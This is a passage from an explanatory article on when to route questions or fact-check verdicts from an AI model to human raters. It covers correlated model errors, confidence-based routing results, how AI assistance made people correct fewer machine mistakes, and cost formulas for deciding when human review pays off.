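machine's accuracy + opportunity items sent to people − risk items sent to people

A router that sent a random half of the 3,957 items to people would gain about 6.4 points and lose about 7.8, so it would score lower than the machine alone. To score higher, it has to find items where people are likely to do better than the machine, which is harder than finding items where the machine is likely to be wrong.

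### Would a second machine do as well?

People and machines often fail on the same items. If their mistakes in the pooled data had been independent, the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7%, not 12.7%. Two models' mistakes overlap even more. On the test items, the correlation was 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's, and 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. A perfect router would have reached 74.9% accuracy by choosing between the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% by choosing between people and either model. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

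*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate pairs do so more often. In one extreme case, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. If a developer replaces raters with a second good model, that model may therefore approve many of the first model's errors.

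### What happened when researchers tried it

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items on facts, specialist knowledge, long texts, reasoning and deception. GPT-5-mini, which has also since been replaced, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. Three to five crowd workers also answered each item. They could search the web and use AI tools, but not rely on AI alone.

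The machine was far better than the crowd on both sets of factual questions:

| Test questions | Machine | People | Best routing without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 98.3% | 81.7% | Not tested |
| All except SimpleQA Verified | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |

Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA Verified out of the routing test because the machine made so few errors on it. They used 40% of the other 1,586 items to choose confidence thresholds and tested the routers on the remaining 952. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four more right answers, which could be due to chance.

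People were right and the machine wrong on only 8.9% of the items. By the same calculation as before, the reverse was true on about 28%, so a router that sent items to people indiscriminately would have introduced about three times as many errors as it corrected. The routers left 93% to 99% of the items to the machine, which was sensible but also left most of the machine's errors uncorrected.

The machine's confidence was of limited help because it was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Confidence was lower on some hard questions, but those were hard for people too. On the 122 test items from the group where its confidence was lowest, the machine got 37.7% right and the crowd's majority vote got 35.2%.

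FACTS Search was an exception. On the 20 questions the machine was least sure about in that dataset, people got nine right and the machine got six. Those three extra answers account for the whole gain on the dataset. Xu and colleagues read the 12 questions on which people beat the machine and found that all of them needed only a simple search, such as finding the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The machine did better when a question required several steps, such as finding who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

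This suggests routing questions by type instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues tried this by turning the earlier findings into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose whether a person or the machine should answer. It sent 98% of the FACTS Search questions to people, and this routing scored 4.2 points lower than the machine alone, though that difference could be chance. A rule derived from one model's mistakes may not suit another model.

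Shi and colleagues also tested confidence-based routers in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human group. For each combination they kept the router that did best on the test questions, which biases the result in the routers' favor. The routers still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Better calibration wasn't enough to decide when a person should step in, because a calibrated model can still be equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The AUC of stated confidence, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker guide, with an AUC of 0.64. One router trained for Gemini kept the machine's verdict every time, so it missed all 418 test questions where people could have corrected that verdict.

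On factual questions, the results were better in some cases. Routing questions between Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy on FACTS Search from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%, half the gain a perfect router would have achieved. With Gemini in place of Sonnet, routing reached at most 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for Gemini alone. A developer using Sonnet would therefore have gained more by switching to Gemini than by routing some questions to people.

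### Why the earlier success didn't carry over

Low confidence was more useful in the DeepMind study because it marked sentences on which people did better than the machine. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people did no better than the machine on low-confidence items.

Search probably mattered as well, because DeepMind's checker and its raters could all search the web, and a rater could look for evidence the checker had missed. The raters also had an easier task than people answering FACTS Search questions, since they only had to judge whether a given sentence was accurate, not find an answer. The two later studies may therefore understate what people can add when they check a claim a model has already made.

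The third difference is skill. DeepMind's crowd was about 7 points less accurate than the checker overall, whereas the crowd in the study by Xu and colleagues was 19 points behind. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier review of over 100 experiments, similarly found that combining people with AI tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), combinations did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by about a third of one. The experiments varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

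Skill can't explain everything, because people and machine were almost equally accurate in the study by Shi and colleagues. Choosing correctly between them in each case would have raised accuracy a lot, but the routers couldn't tell which to choose. All the raters in these studies were crowd workers, and specialists might be better at recognising when to overrule a machine. The specialists who audited a fact checker's verdicts in effect acted as their own router, and their final accuracy was about halfway between the checker's and a perfect router's. However, their growing suspicion of every claim may have helped them.

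### Assistance can use up the opportunity

Routing works only if people keep making different mistakes from the machine. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help that could make those mistakes more alike. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

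| | People alone | With Sonnet's three answers | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but people corrected far fewer of the machine's mistakes. For Sonnet, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to 0.347 × 0.206 = 7.1%. This lowers the accuracy of a perfect router from 78.0% to about 72%. A developer who looked only at the first row might even choose Gemini's method, thinking it was an improvement.

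The worst result was on FACTS Search, where people who saw Sonnet's three answers were 26.3 points less accurate than people without help. The Sonnet assistant couldn't search, although the version of Sonnet that Shi and colleagues used as the machine could. This is strong evidence against showing raters an assistant's guesses from memory, but weak evidence about assistants that look things up.

Gemini's method could mislead people in a less obvious way. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. The correct answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. Three raters each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

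Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. They also found two of their own mistakes that would have distorted the comparison. Leftover ratings from an earlier phase gave the unassisted group about seven votes per FACTS Search question instead of three, which made working alone look better than it was. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people typed them, but almost none from the group with Gemini's help. They corrected both mistakes before calculating the results, but a developer running a similar test could easily miss them.

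### When a human check is worth its cost

Suppose the machine is right on a share m of some group of claims, and people would be right on a share a of the same claims. A wrong verdict costs L, and a human check costs C. The expected cost per claim is:

Keep the machine's verdict: (1 − m) × L

Use the human verdict: C + (1 − a) × L

The check is worthwhile if the second is smaller, which means:

C < (a − m) × L

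If people are no more accurate than the machine on a set of claims, having them check those claims is not worthwhile, however serious an error would be. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive a more general version of this rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, building on Chow's older rule for when a program should decline to decide.

The DeepMind study provides numbers for an example. On the 280 doubtful sentences, a − m was 0.713 − 0.605 = 0.108. Each sentence in the study received 5.5 ratings on average, and raters completed 25.2 an hour, so one majority verdict took about 13 minutes of work. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that costs $3.27, and the check pays for itself if:

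L > $3.27 ÷ 0.108 ≈ $30

Each extra correct verdict therefore takes about two hours of work. That may be too much for one label among thousands in a training set but worthwhile for a claim about a drug dose.

Slower work can still be better value for money. When raters saw quotations from sources, they completed only 14.8 ratings an hour, but their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Practice may explain part of the improvement. With the same number of votes, each sentence would cost about $5.57 and each extra correct verdict about $23.

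For the other 1,638 sentences, the same calculation gives accuracies of about 92% for the checker and 82% for the crowd, so paying the crowd to replace the checker's verdicts would have made the results worse.

Some errors do more harm than others. In an example from Yu and colleagues, missing a problem is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer never errs, an "all clear" is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but an alarm is worth reviewing only when that chance exceeds 33%. By the same reasoning, a developer who worries most about missing false medical claims should have people review more of the checker's "accurate" verdicts than its "inaccurate" ones.

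### Spending a fixed budget

Developers often have a fixed number of hours for checking instead of a price for each error. They should then start with the claims where an hour of checking prevents the most harm, which aren't always the claims most likely to be wrong.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of choosing which answers to review when only 144 of 720 could be checked. Half of the 720 answers were wrong. One method ranked answers by their chance of being wrong. The other also considered how easily the available evidence could correct the error and how much harm the error might do. Nearly every answer that either method selected was wrong, but the first method found about 43 errors that the evidence could correct, while the second found about 102.

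The researchers planted the errors and used fixed rules to decide which ones were correctable, so the test doesn't show what real reviewers would achieve. In the run that Park and colleagues describe in detail, the second method left out of review all 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because such errors are hard to correct from a source. A developer who wants to reduce overconfidence would need to reserve some of the review budget for such answers.

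Confidence-based routing also leaves the machine's high-confidence mistakes unreviewed. In the DeepMind study, the checker made about 111 mistakes on the 280 doubtful sentences and about 125 on the sentences it kept, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. To estimate how many high-confidence mistakes remain, a developer has to spend part of the budget on reviewing a random sample of the verdicts that the machine would normally keep. The reviewers need to be more accurate than the machine on those claims, and the DeepMind crowd was not.
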